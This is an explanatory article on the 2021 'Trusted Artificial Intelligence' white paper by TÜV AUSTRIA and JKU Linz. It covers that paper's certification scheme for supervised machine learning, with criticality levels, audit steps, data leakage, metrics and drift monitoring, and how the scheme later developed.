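# "Trusted Artificial Intelligence: Towards Certification of Machine Learning Applications": the 2021 proposal by TÜV AUSTRIA and JKU Linz

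## What the paper proposed and which applications it covers

In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) proposed a way for an outside auditor to certify machine learning software, which learns its behavior from example data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The white paper is dated March 17, 2021 and has eight authors. Five of them (Sebastian Eder, Johannes Weissenböck, Christoph Schwald, Thomas Doms and Tom Vogt) worked for TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and inspection company with about 2,000 employees. The other three (Philip Matthias Winter, Sepp Hochreiter and Bernhard Nessler) came from the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU).

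"Trusted Artificial Intelligence" aims to explain the principles of machine learning in simple terms, discuss the problems that matter for certification, and take a first step from existing certification procedures toward one for machine learning. That first step resulted in the core of the paper, a list of about 200 requirements called the audit catalog.

APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release, credits the scheme to TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV AUSTRIA, JKU and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg (SCCH), an Austrian research center. But SCCH was not an author institution in 2021. It joined in 2022, as Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues report in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (2025), the white paper for the catalog's second edition. The mix-up is understandable because SCCH's research director wrote one of the two endorsements at the front of the 2021 paper,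 and Nessler, a JKU author in 2021, is listed under SCCH in 2025.

Certification here means that an independent third party confirms that a product, person or process meets stated requirements. A certificate is only as reliable as its requirements and auditors. Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs shows only that the requirements in their own catalog have been met. It is not part of an accredited scheme, and it does not replace the assessment that the EU's 2024 AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

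The 2021 authors want certificates to produce "reliance", a word they prefer to "trust". They argue that people already look for reliability in technical products, while trust has other meanings in fields such as cryptography. Still, the paper's title begins with "Trusted", and TÜV AUSTRIA sells the certificate as TRUSTED AI.

Winter and colleagues' proposal stems more from concern about developers than about methods. Drag-and-drop tools let almost anyone build a model, and a beginner can easily report its performance on its training data instead of on new data. Winter and colleagues therefore think some initial distrust of machine learning products may be justified.

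### Supervised learning and the i.i.d. assumption

The scheme covers supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. For example, to train a camera system to spot badly closed bottle caps, an engineer collects n photos and an inspector labels each one "closed" or "leaking". In the paper's notation, the dataset is D = {S₁, …, Sₙ}. Each data point Sᵢ is a pair (xᵢ, zᵢ), where xᵢ is the photo as a list of pixel values and zᵢ is the inspector's label, also called the target.

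The developer then looks for a function f that turns photos into labels. The function comes from a model class F, for example neural networks of a certain design, and its behavior depends on a set of adjustable numbers Φ, the parameters. For photo xᵢ the model outputs yᵢ = f(xᵢ, Φ), and the developer wants yᵢ to come close to zᵢ. A loss function puts a number on each miss. Training is a search for the parameters that make the sum of these numbers as small as possible:

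min over Φ of Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, zᵢ)

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for labels like "closed" and "leaking", and it penalizes confident wrong answers heavily. For a quantity such as the fill level, the loss could be the squared distance between output and target.

A small sum proves little by itself, since a flexible model can memorize the photos. Developers therefore split the data into three sets. They fit Φ on the training set, use the validation set to choose between candidate models, and use the test set only at the end, to measure the model they picked. Winter and colleagues add that developers should not even see the test data before then.

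The plant can use the test score to estimate performance on next month's bottles only if the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that all data points, past and future, come independently from one unchanging process. Ten photos of the same bottle are not independent, and the last nine add little information. If a new supplier's caps reflect more light, the data are no longer identically distributed. "Trusted Artificial Intelligence" describes i.i.d. as the mathematical assumption that developers most often leave unchecked.

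### Conditions for entry

An application qualifies under the 2021 catalog if it meets these conditions:

- It uses supervised learning. This rules out reinforcement learning, unsupervised learning (finding structure in data without labels), meta learning and active learning.
- Its criticality level (CL), the paper's grade from 1 to 4 for how much harm a failure could do, is 1 or 2.
- The developer has a representative test set with correct labels.
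- The data for training, validation and testing and the data in use all follow the same distribution, and that distribution does not change after deployment.
- The model stays frozen after certification. Even a small update goes back to the auditors, although a recertification usually takes less time than the first round.

One catalog entry, which is almost a sixth condition, requires the applicant to show that no method without machine learning would solve the task well enough. This requirement matters in practice, because Schweighofer and colleagues report that the typical findings of their audits include tasks that a simple rule-based system could have handled.

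The proposal is limited to supervised learning partly because the targets are known, so an auditor can compare each output with the right answer and use long-established theory to judge how much those comparisons show. Industry also used supervised learning heavily in 2021. The reasons for the cap at CL 2 are partly commercial, since the authors cite an urgent industrial need and expect low-risk applications to be more common than dangerous ones. They also acknowledge that the higher levels need research and field experience that they did not yet have. A labelled test set is required because nobody can properly investigate how the system handles unexpected situations without one.

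The requirement that distributions match excludes cases like automated driving, where developers often gather data in the United States or Europe and the cars then drive somewhere else. "Trusted Artificial Intelligence" calls this mismatch a domain gap (the more common term is distribution shift) and lists it as an unsolved problem for certification. The data must also stay i.i.d., which is harder to verify than the other conditions because an auditor can check labels and model versions on the day of the audit, but not next year's data. Elsewhere the catalog softens this condition to a distribution that remains "quasi-stationary" until recertification, which is still an assumption about the future.

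The freeze is necessary because changing the parameters produces a new function, to which the old test results don't apply. Schweighofer and colleagues later explained this in statistical terms, saying that the guarantees hold only for the exact parameters that the auditors tested.

### The argument against reinforcement learning

The proposal leaves out reinforcement learning. In this kind of learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, without being given the right answers. Winter and colleagues explain the exclusion with the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go.

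In theory someone could compute the optimal move in every Go position, but "Trusted Artificial Intelligence" assumes that nobody can, as is usually the case in real tasks. The correct move is by definition the best one, so nobody, including an auditor, can tell whether a given AlphaGo move was correct. The paper calls it a fallacy to think that an auditor could at least certify that the agent never makes "silly" mistakes. A move that looks silly may win the game precisely because no other player would have dared to make it, and an agent that has to avoid such moves might lose. The paper concludes that enforcing a guarantee always reduces performance unless the guarantee is perfectly aligned with the goal.

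"Always" is too strong. A rule that removes options cannot improve the best achievable result, but it doesn't lower it if the best play never needed the forbidden moves. Real agents are also imperfect, and a rule that blocks blunders can help them win more often. Many buyers would also gladly give up some performance for a guarantee. For example, a warehouse robot that never exceeds walking pace moves fewer boxes, but most warehouses would probably accept that.

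The larger problem is the jump from a single move to the whole system. An auditor could have AlphaGo play 1,000 games against a fixed pool of opponents and compare the proportion it wins with a threshold, just as with accuracy on 1,000 test photos. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the usual performance measure for such agents similarly, as the total reward collected over an episode. Supervised learning also lacks the guarantee that "Trusted Artificial Intelligence" finds missing in Go. A model that inspects bottle caps with 99% accuracy still misjudges about one bottle in a hundred, and nobody knows in advance which one.

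The AlphaGo example shows that auditors cannot certify single decisions as correct, but it leaves open whether they can certify the agent. The authors partly acknowledge this when they write that reinforcement learning needs "different approaches" to get certifiable performance measures, but they put those approaches outside the scope of their work. Other researchers were already studying such approaches, and safe reinforcement learning is one of the six topics in the literature review *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (2021).

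A better reason for caution is that an agent's actions change the situations it meets next, so its individual steps are not independent samples. An auditor would have to sample whole episodes, often in a simulator that may differ from the real world. Another reason is that the reward can be a poor measure of what people want. Win rate is a fair test of a Go program because winning is the goal of the game. But Winter and colleagues describe a system that learns to maximize engagement on a social media platform and ends up recommending radical political content, even though it would do very well in an audit of its reward.

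### White boxes and black boxes

"Trusted Artificial Intelligence" argues that machine learning models are white boxes, because they consist of basic mathematical operations that a developer can trace down to the last bit and repeat with the same result. This answers a popular objection, raised even against supervised learning, that a system can't be certified when nobody knows how it works. Models are closed to customers only because providers restrict access.

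With a true black box, an auditor could see only inputs and outputs. The paper argues that the auditor would have to try every possible input to be sure of the system's behavior, and could not assume that similar inputs lead to similar outputs. This is infeasible in practice, since even a grayscale photo of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 10^24,000 possible versions. The paper therefore labels the white box "Certification possible" and the black box "Certification impossible".

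*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that a person with access to a model's internals may still have no hope of grasping how its many operations add up to a decision, and it deliberately leaves interpretability out of its definition of "white box". Other writers use "black box" for this opacity. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), for instance, applies the term to AI whose internal workings and decision-making logic are often opaque. In that sense, a large neural network is a black box even when its internals are accessible. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters to a reader who takes "white box" to mean that someone understands the model.

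The authors do not want to close the gap by making models justify their decisions, either. They argue that humans mostly justify complex decisions after the fact, and that a convincing explanation need not be true. Schweighofer and colleagues similarly write that current methods may catch a model using the wrong features, such as a watermark in an image, but that to their knowledge no method can establish that it uses the right ones.

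The claim about testing every input is weaker. Suppose a closed system errs on at least 1% of the inputs it receives in use. If an auditor draws 300 of those inputs independently at random, the chance that the system gets them all right is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 correct results are decent evidence for an error rate below 1%, and the auditor can get them without inspecting the system's internals. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. Open systems need sampling just as much. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022), another white paper, describes exhaustive testing as infeasible for AI systems on common tasks and makes no exception for those an auditor can inspect. Winter and colleagues themselves require a minimum score on a test set.

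Sampling provides little assurance about very rare inputs or inputs that an attacker has designed to cause errors. It also depends on facts that are hard to check from outside, above all whether any test photos were in the training data. Schweighofer and colleagues call it an illusion that performance tests alone can resolve the risks of an AI system.

This is a good argument mainly for access to data, code and development records. Winter and colleagues do work this way. They describe their audit as white-box testing of the data and algorithms that lead to the model, and dismiss attempts to interpret the finished model as "non-constructive". Their case would have been stronger if it had rested only on access to these materials. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can support a weaker certificate, and the paper doesn't rule that out.

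### How far the scope has widened

In 2021 the authors planned to extend the catalog to riskier applications and to other kinds of machine learning. TÜV AUSTRIA's public offer has since expanded mostly toward riskier applications. Schweighofer and colleagues discuss safety-critical and high-risk systems throughout and never repeat the cap at CL 2. In a September press release, TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) presented the new framework as a basis for certifying AI in areas such as medicine, industry and mobility. In a second release in November, TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) offered performance tests, inspections and preparation for certification to providers of critical systems under the AI Act.

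On its service page, *Solution*, TÜV AUSTRIA still limited certification to supervised learning in May 2026 and promised that other models would follow. It had made the same promise in nearly the same words in April 2025, before the new white paper came out.

The restriction matters most for foundation models, of which language models are the best known. These are large models trained on broad data, which others then adapt to many tasks. Schweighofer and colleagues explain foundation models at length, along with agents that carry out multi-step tasks and models that reason in intermediate steps, as candidates for the next generation of systems that need certification. They ask, but don't answer, whether auditors should assess a reasoning model's intermediate steps as well as its final output. Their list of biases to investigate now includes some specific to chatbots, such as sensitivity to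 the wording of a prompt. But in the closing chapter they say the framework is for systems with a specific intended use, and they leave foundation models without such a use to future work.

Whether a language model qualifies therefore seems to depend on its use. A model that a company has fine-tuned to sort complaints into five departments fits supervised learning well enough, because each complaint has a right department and a labelled test set can measure the error rate. The same model used as a general assistant has no fixed set of right answers. Developers also often train such assistants with reinforcement learning on human preferences, which does not meet the 2021 conditions. Even the complaint sorter may have trouble meeting the 2021 catalog's requirement to document how the pre-training data came about, including data from third parties. A company that builds on someone else's language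 model will often be unable to supply this documentation.

The freeze on certified models has loosened a little, at least in principle. Schweighofer and colleagues think that careful refinement "should be possible" if the new version passes the same assessments and the auditors correct for the greater chance of a bad model passing by luck when it is tested repeatedly. They have not yet worked out what should happen when customers fine-tune a certified model themselves, or who would then be legally responsible.

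Some of the recent work resembles what the 2021 paper describes. According to APA-OTS's *TRUSTIFAI und TÜV AUSTRIA schließen erfolgreiche KI-Inspektion für Global Hydro ab* (2026), TRUSTIFAI and TÜV AUSTRIA finished inspecting a system that detects and measures sediment wear on hydropower turbines. This is a narrow industrial task, and the system's output can be checked against a physical quantity.

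## How an application is graded and audited

Auditors need to know an application's criticality level before an audit can begin. Winter and colleagues based the four levels on the criticality pyramid of the Data Ethics Commission, a panel that advised the German government, and on the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, a US government body for information security. The pyramid ranks algorithmic systems by their potential for harm, with no regulation for most of them and a ban on those at the top.

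| Level | Harm if the system fails (examples) | What the developer must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| CL 1 | No risk to living beings or confidential data; no ethical or privacy concerns | Basic minimum requirements of competent development |
| CL 2 | Limited, temporary injury; short outages of non-critical data or services; ethical violations without identifiable harm to actual persons | Industry standards and current best practice |
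| CL 3 | Death or lifelong impairment; environmental damage; data manipulation with severe financial consequences; attackers in control of the system | Great care in development and documentation; safety and security measures beyond the usual best practice |
| CL 4 | Many deaths or lifelong impairments; permanent environmental damage; loss of data or services that the organization cannot survive | Everything in CL 3, plus formal securing and validation of every component |

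The most serious harm an application could cause determines its level, so one that could kill someone is at CL 3 even if it is harmless to privacy, data and the environment. Every item in the audit catalog also has a level, and a certificate requires all the items at its level and below. In the section on model selection, which the white paper prints as a sample, a CL 1 applicant has to satisfy four items and a CL 2 applicant six. One of the two extra items is a field test with entirely new data.

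The levels measure only how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is. Functional safety engineers usually combine the two, as in the definition that TÜV AUSTRIA's slides *Trusted AI* (2023) take from the standard IEC 61508. Leaving out likelihood prevents developers from arguing for a lower level by promising that the model rarely fails, a claim the audit is supposed to test. But it also means that a system that causes a small harm to a million people every day can stay at a low level.

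### Two illustrations

Neither white paper grades the following two applications, so the levels given here are only illustrations.

Schweighofer and colleagues describe a camera system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts. If it misses a scratch, a customer gets a scratched part. Nobody gets hurt, so the system is CL 1 as long as the photos contain no trade secrets. If the manufacturer trains the same system to find cracks in load-bearing parts, a missed crack could bring down a crane and kill someone. The system is then CL 3, and the 2021 scheme can't certify it even if it makes fewer mistakes than the scratch detector.

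The second illustration is a hiring tool that wrongly ranks many qualified women near the bottom. CL 2 covers ethical violations "without identifiable harm to actual persons", but here a particular woman has lost a job, which seems to put the tool above CL 2. Yet none of the examples for CL 3 fits either, unless a lost job counts as being restricted for life. An auditor could therefore choose either level, and the choice determines whether the tool can get a certificate. CL 3 is probably the better reading, because the limit on CL 2 is explicit and the table only gives examples. A leak of the applicants' CVs would be similarly hard to classify, because CL 1 rules out any loss of confidential data and CL 2 mentions only temporary outages.

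The EU AI Act leaves less room for interpretation because it classifies many systems by their intended use. Its high-risk uses include employment, as Schweighofer and colleagues note, so a tool that ranks applicants normally has to meet strict requirements on data quality, transparency, human oversight and robustness. The white paper could not have adopted the Act's categories because the European Commission proposed its draft a month later, in April 2021.

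By October 2023, TÜV AUSTRIA had revised the table. CL 3 now includes serious ethical or data protection concerns, which settles the hiring tool's level, and threats to an organization's existence, which used to be in CL 4. CL 4 now means "unacceptable", with government social scoring as an example, and no longer requires formal validation. That requirement was hard to reconcile with the rest of the 2021 paper, in which Winter and colleagues call it impossible to prove correctness mathematically.

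### From the requirements catalog to the certificate

The audit procedure of Winter and colleagues has eight steps:

1. The applicant receives the requirements catalog, which explains the purpose of each subject area. The auditors keep the full audit catalog, with its additional proof requirements and notes, to themselves.
2. The developers do a gap analysis. They go through the requirements and look for missing safeguards, undocumented processes and missing evidence.
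3. At a kick-off meeting, the auditors and developers define exactly what the certificate will cover. For the scratch detector, this could be one version of the model, one type of camera and a certain range of part sizes.
4. The auditors review the documents, including process descriptions, specifications and the assignment of responsibilities.
5. They interview the people responsible for each process.
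6. They carry out a technical inspection, in which they check records such as test reports, meeting logs and measurement results.
7. They present the results orally and in a written report. It lists every checkpoint and how they examined it, and divides the failures into substantial and non-substantial nonconformities.
8. If the audit was successful, the applicant gets the certificate.

TÜV AUSTRIA estimates that the whole process takes three to four months. The certificate is valid for three years, with a monitoring audit every year or after major changes. In the 2023 slides, TÜV AUSTRIA schedules these audits for the first and second years, followed by recertification.

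The gap analysis may be the hardest step for the applicant. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), a paper on the same certificate, reports that even advanced developers reach the limits of their abilities when implementing and documenting its testing principles in a certifiable way.

What counts as passing is less clear. Applicants must fulfill every item at their level, but the catalog requires them to fulfill the items it marks as critical "entirely", which suggests that partial fulfillment can be enough for the others. Winter and colleagues don't explain how many non-substantial nonconformities an application can have and still be certified, or whether the developer has to fix them by a deadline. The auditors' notes are confidential, which makes it harder for applicants to tailor their evidence to a checklist but also prevents buyers from telling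 how strict the audit was.

### Monitoring and retraining after certification

With only a yearly audit, if the plant installs new lamps in February and the photos get brighter, the auditors may not find out until the following January. The proposal therefore makes continuous monitoring a condition for keeping the certificate, with an alarm when performance drops.

Ideally, the company would monitor accuracy. But then someone has to keep labelling new data, and companies often buy an AI system precisely to avoid that work. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest watching the inputs instead, and they justify this with an inequality:

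|err_p(f) − err_q(f)| ≤ d(p, q)

Here p is the distribution of inputs at the time of the test, q is the distribution now, and err is the average error of the model f under either distribution. The distance d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probability under p and its probability under q. If d is 0.03, the average error has risen by at most 3 percentage points.

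The inequality assumes that the right answer for a given photo stays the same. If a customer becomes stricter and starts rejecting hairline scratches, d is zero because the photos look the same, but the error rate goes up. Measuring d is also very hard for photos with thousands of pixels. The method that Schweighofer and colleagues propose first compresses the data with a neural network and then compares the compressed versions. Compression can reduce the distance between two distributions but never increase it, so a small measured distance doesn't prove that the real distance is small. An alarm is therefore fairly good evidence that something has changed, but the lack of an alarm is much weaker evidence that nothing has.

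After an alarm, the company labels a fresh sample and checks whether the change has hurt the model's performance. If the plant has started to make more red parts and the model still meets its threshold on each color separately, the company can leave the model as it is. Otherwise, the company may have to retrain it. Neural networks tend to lose what they learned earlier when they are trained on new data, so a model retrained on red parts may get worse at blue ones.

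The retrained model also has to pass the tests again, with a correction for repeated testing. Without one, if an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three such models gets through is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Schweighofer and colleagues propose two ways to keep the overall chance at 5%:

- **Fixed sequence testing:** The auditors test the versions in order, each at the full 5%, and stop for good at the first failure.
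- **The fallback procedure:** The auditors divide the 5% among the planned versions in advance. With five versions, each gets 1%. If the first version passes, its 1% carries over and the auditors test the second at 2%. If a version fails, its allowance is lost and the next one starts again at 1%.

The stricter levels make the test harder to pass. With a required accuracy of 90% and 200 test photos, a version needs 188 correct answers at the 5% level and 190 at the 1% level. Fixed sequence testing avoids this, but one failed update blocks all later ones. The fallback procedure doesn't have that problem, but the company has to plan its updates in advance, and few software companies know how many versions they will release. Schweighofer and colleagues describe this part of their work as ongoing research.

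### The chapters on security, ethics and data protection

The three main chapters of the audit catalog cover security in software development, functional requirements for the data and the model, and ethics and data protection. Winter and colleagues count 33 sections, but the sections they list add up to 56: 21 on security, 12 on functional requirements, 9 on ethics and 14 on data protection. The first two chapters have 33 sections in total, so their count seems to leave out the third. It is unclear whether their figure of about 200 requirements leaves it out too. TÜV AUSTRIA's slides also give 33 sections, but about 300 requirements.

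Much of the security chapter comes from a catalog that TÜV AUSTRIA already had for ordinary software. The white paper prints only the section headings, such as "Training", "Patch Management" and "Cloud and Third-party Sources". Judging by these, an auditor of the scratch detector would probably ask when the developers last had security training, who can install a new model on the production line, and whether installations are recorded. The auditor would probably also ask how soon the plant would get a fix for a flaw in the image-processing library, and which cloud provider stores the photos.

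These questions would suit almost any software, but Schweighofer and colleagues also want developers to consider attacks specific to AI. In an inversion attack, someone uses a model to infer information it should not reveal, such as details of its training data. In an evasion attack, someone manipulates an input so that the model misclassifies it. For example, a job applicant could hide keywords in white text on a CV. In their audits, they often find that developers have not considered malicious users.

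The third chapter applies when a system uses personal data or directly affects people. The scratch detector could skip most of it, unless workers appear in the photos. For the hiring tool, an auditor might ask ethical questions, such as whether a recruiter can overrule the ranking, whether applicants know that software ranks them, and whether a blind person can use the application form. On data protection, they might ask why the tool needs a date of birth, how long the company keeps CVs, who can open them, and how applicants can get a copy of their data. Schweighofer and colleagues add that whenever a system processes personal data, someone has to assess how it affects the rights of the people concerned.

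Schweighofer and colleagues describe the security requirements as a baseline and say that AI systems with relevant risks need separate certification under standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which covers how an organization manages information security, or the IEC 62443 series, which covers industrial control systems. The catalog also checks only the core requirements of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. So a buyer can't conclude from the certificate alone that a system is secure or complies with the GDPR. TÜV AUSTRIA's service page could easily give a different impression, since it advertises 21 test categories "for protection against external manipulation" without mentioning the other standards.

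### Ethical goals and biased labels

Winter and colleagues think developers should put ethical choices into the definition of the system's goal and never distort the input data or the model to achieve them. They give the example of a model that predicts a person's current salary from a CV. If women in the data earn less than men, an accurate model will predict lower salaries for them. Raising the women's salaries in the training data would make the model inaccurate and hide the pay gap. The goal of a system that sets salaries, however, can include equal pay.

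This rule is sensible for salaries, because the labels are facts, but it works less well when the labels are themselves biased decisions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied for jobs in the past, and 50 in each group were qualified. The recruiters hired 45 of the qualified men, 30 of the qualified women and nobody else. A hiring tool that copies these decisions perfectly will score 100% on a test set labelled the same way, but it will reject 20 of the 50 qualified women and only 5 of the 50 qualified men. Adding "regardless of gender" to the goal definition changes nothing if training still only compares the tool's output with the old decisions. Removing gender from the data may not help much either, because a model can often infer it from other features, as Schweighofer and colleagues point out.

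A defender of the rule could reply that these labels are wrong, because the goal is to find qualified people and the labels record whom the recruiters preferred. New labels from an independent panel would then correct the data rather than distort it. This is a good reply, and it fits the catalog's demand for correct labels. But developers would then have to change the data for an ethical reason, and the rule doesn't tell them which changes count as corrections. The 2021 catalog also expects them to resolve societal biases, which is difficult if they can't change the data or the assumptions built into the model.

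The 2025 white paper is more permissive. Schweighofer and colleagues accept interventions in the data, the training process or the finished model's predictions, as long as the developer justifies the choice and assesses its effects. The developer must also choose a fairness measure and a threshold in advance. This is a better position, but whether a tool passes now depends heavily on the measure. "Equal opportunity" compares how often the tool accepts deserving applicants from each group. If the old labels define who is deserving, the tool in the example accepts 100% of deserving applicants in both groups and looks perfectly fair. "Statistical parity" compares the overall acceptance rates, which are 45% for men and 30% for women.

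### Checking that a process exists

Winter and colleagues write that in an audit it is often "more constructive" to check that a process exists than to verify that it is correct. Suppose the developers of the scratch detector have 50,000 labelled photos. An expert could take weeks to check every label. It takes much less time to confirm from the records that two inspectors labelled each photo independently and a third settled any disagreements. The auditor doesn't need to be an expert on paint to do this, and the developers can keep using the process to label new photos after the audit.

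However, a process can exist and still give wrong results. If both inspectors learned from the same faulty guide, they will agree on the wrong labels, and the records will show no problem. Developers can also follow a process and ignore its findings. Schweighofer and colleagues report audits in which developers ignored an analysis of unusual cases that pointed to systematic weaknesses, because the model's validation score seemed good enough. An auditor who only confirmed that the analysis existed would have missed this.

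That finding suggests the auditors look more closely than the 2021 remark implies. TÜV AUSTRIA says its audits also check whether processes are implemented and effective, and *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* describes the certificate as covering the quality of the final product as well as its development. The sample from the 2021 catalog also includes some direct requirements for correctness, such as that no information leaks between the training and test data.

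The field test is a weaker point because an independent party has to supervise it only from CL 3 upward. At CL 2, the developers could run it themselves and give the auditors the documentation. In the 2023 slides, TÜV AUSTRIA criticizes the planned AI Act for demanding extensive documentation without setting verifiable quality requirements. The same criticism applies to any audit item that a company can satisfy with a document alone. It would be reasonable to accept documents as proof of staff training but check labels, data splits and test results directly. However, the auditors' instructions are confidential, so outsiders can't see which items TÜV AUSTRIA checks directly.

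## How the data and the model are tested

The audit catalog's chapter on functional requirements covers a project from the first idea to daily use. Winter and colleagues want developers to begin by writing down what the application is for, how well it has to perform and who is responsible for what. The developers then document where the data came from, check every processing step and look for biases. The type of model, the loss function and the evaluation metric have to fit the task, and the training has to be reproducible. After training, the developers test the model with edge cases, distorted inputs and deliberate attacks. If they move it to another computer system, they must guarantee that it still computes exactly the same function, because even standard exchange formats can introduce small differences. The remaining sections cover operation, failures, documentation and explainability.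 The explainability section is meant for CL 3 and 4, so it did not apply in 2021, when the scheme only went up to CL 2.

### The six entries on model selection

The white paper includes only one of these 12 sections, on model selection, and leaves out the auditors' notes. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that outside auditors therefore can't use the catalog to certify a model. The six printed entries are the best public evidence of how demanding the audit was.

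| Entry | Level | Critical? | What the applicant has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML approach | CL 1 | No | Other methods can't solve the task well enough, and supervised learning suits it |
| Training and validation data | CL 1 | Yes | Every part of the split is representative, no information leaks between the parts, and the way of splitting fits the task |
| Test data | CL 1 | Yes | The test set is representative, nobody used it during development, and the model's score on it meets the minimum performance requirements |
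| Field test | CL 2 | Yes | The model meets the experts' and auditors' requirements on entirely new data, under safe and realistic conditions |
| Feature engineering | CL 1 | No | Domain and ML experts consider the hand-designed inputs adequate for the task |
| ML implementation | CL 2 | No | The algorithms match the literature, and the developers use an established software framework or justify their own |

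All three critical entries are meant to keep the data used to test the model separate from the data used to develop it. None of them sets a required number of test cases.

### Choosing a metric

A model can also do well on a clean test and still be useless. Winter and colleagues give the example of 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. A model that always answers "healthy" is right 9,900 times, so its accuracy is 99%, but it finds none of the ill patients. A model that finds 94 of them and wrongly flags 198 healthy patients is far more useful, but its accuracy is only 98%.

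The white paper recommends recall, the proportion of ill patients that the model finds, or the miss rate, the proportion it overlooks. A model that labels every patient ill has perfect recall, so the developer needs a second measure, such as precision, the proportion of flagged patients who are ill. The second model's precision is 94 out of 292, or 32%. That may be acceptable if flagged patients then have a blood test, but not if they have surgery.

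Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, argue that such choices are value judgments as well as technical ones. Even using plain accuracy involves a value judgment, because a missed melanoma and a false alarm count as equally bad. The EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" for high-risk systems but gives no number, and no standard clarifying the requirement had been adopted when they wrote. They expect the coming standards to regulate the procedure and leave the hard choices to providers. The 2021 catalog also leaves these choices to the developer, but an ML or domain expert on the audit team checks whether the requirements are reasonable.

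### How answers leak into the test

Data leakage occurs when a model gets information during development that it will not have in use. Winter and colleagues take their main example from research on preterm birth. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, examined studies that tried to predict preterm birth from electrical signals of the uterus. These studies used a public dataset of 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended in preterm birth.

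Preterm births are so rare that a model can misclassify them and still score well in training. Many researchers therefore used oversampling, which adds artificial cases that resemble the rare ones. Balancing this dataset would take 224 artificial preterm records, about six for each real one. If researchers split the data into training and test sets after oversampling, a real record may end up in the test set while several near-copies of it are in the training set. The model can then classify that record correctly just by matching it to the near-copies. Splitting first and oversampling only the training set prevents this.

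Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt 11 studies that they suspected of this mistake. Seven of the studies had reported AUCs between 0.89 and 0.99. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random preterm case above a random term case, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers came close to the reported values only when they oversampled before splitting the data. When they split the data first, which is the correct order, the same seven methods scored between 0.47 and 0.62.

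The white paper gets two details wrong. It claims that all papers on the dataset contain this mistake, but Vandewiele and colleagues found 24 machine learning studies, suspected the mistake in 11 and considered three sound. It also describes the problem as identical data points in both sets. The methods in these studies mostly create new records that are similar but not identical, so an auditor who only searches for duplicates could miss them.

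A better check is to read the code and see whether the data is split before or after oversampling. Another is to run the whole procedure on random data. Vandewiele and colleagues did this with 10,000 random points and random labels, so there was nothing to learn. Oversampling before the split still produced an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.48 when the split came first. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) checks whether the scores published in this literature are numerically possible given the experiment described. An auditor could run this check before seeing any code.

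In a 2013 contest on the data science platform Kaggle to recognize whale calls in audio recordings, one team reached almost 100% accuracy with a model that used only the files' length, time stamps and order. Splitting the training and test data correctly doesn't help here, because both contain the same clues. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest training a model on each input feature separately. If file length alone predicts the answer, something is wrong. The field test could also expose the leak if the new recordings don't come with the same clues, but CL 1 applicants don't have to do it.

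Schweighofer and colleagues describe a similar problem in a well-known model for detecting pneumonia. Its developers split 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients at random, so images of the same person were in both the training and the validation data, and the model could memorize features of individual patients. When the developers later kept each patient's images together, performance dropped. The 2021 catalog covers this case only indirectly, by requiring that the splitting method fit the data.

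### Model size and loss function

The white paper also lists choosing the wrong class of models as a pitfall, and the catalog has entries on whether the model's capacity suits the task. A model that is too simple misses its targets, and the developers notice. One that is too flexible usually scores much better on the training set than on the test set. But a large gap between the two scores is a weak reason on its own to fail an applicant, since a model can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new data.

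The last pitfall is more doubtful. Winter and colleagues write that tasks with several classes "require" the cross-entropy loss, and that the mathematical assumptions behind squared error are wrong for them. They probably mean that squared error is the natural choice when deviations follow a normal distribution, which class labels do not. That is true, but it doesn't make squared error invalid. Suppose that a proportion q of the bottles that look a certain way are leaking, and the model outputs a probability p. The average squared error is then

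q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is smallest when p equals q, so squared error also rewards the correct probability. The same holds for more than two classes.

The experiments don't support the claim either. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, trained the same neural networks with both losses on 28 tasks. Squared error gave equal or better accuracy in 22 of them, including 12 of 14 language tasks and 7 of 8 speech recognition tasks. Cross-entropy did slightly better in computer vision, mostly because of one model. Most of the settings favored cross-entropy because they came from papers that had tuned them for it, but squared error needed a higher learning rate and, with 42 or more classes, a rescaled loss. Hui and Belkin did not study how reliable the models' probabilities were.

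Cross-entropy remains a sensible default, but an auditor who recorded a nonconformity just because a developer used squared error would be making a mistake.

### What the 2021 paper left open

Winter and colleagues want models to meet their minimum performance requirements (MPRs) "in a statistically significant fashion", but they give no statistical test, significance level or sample size. Under the test data entry as printed, a model that gets 18 of 20 cases right would pass when the MPR is 90%. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would get at least 18 right about 40% of the time. They also require representative data but don't explain how to establish that data is representative.

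The same group's later work fills both gaps with a principle called functional trustworthiness. Developers define the domain of use precisely enough that someone can draw random cases from it. They then derive minimum performance requirements from the risks and use statistical tests to check whether the finished model meets them. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* compares this to measuring a drug's efficacy in a randomized trial.

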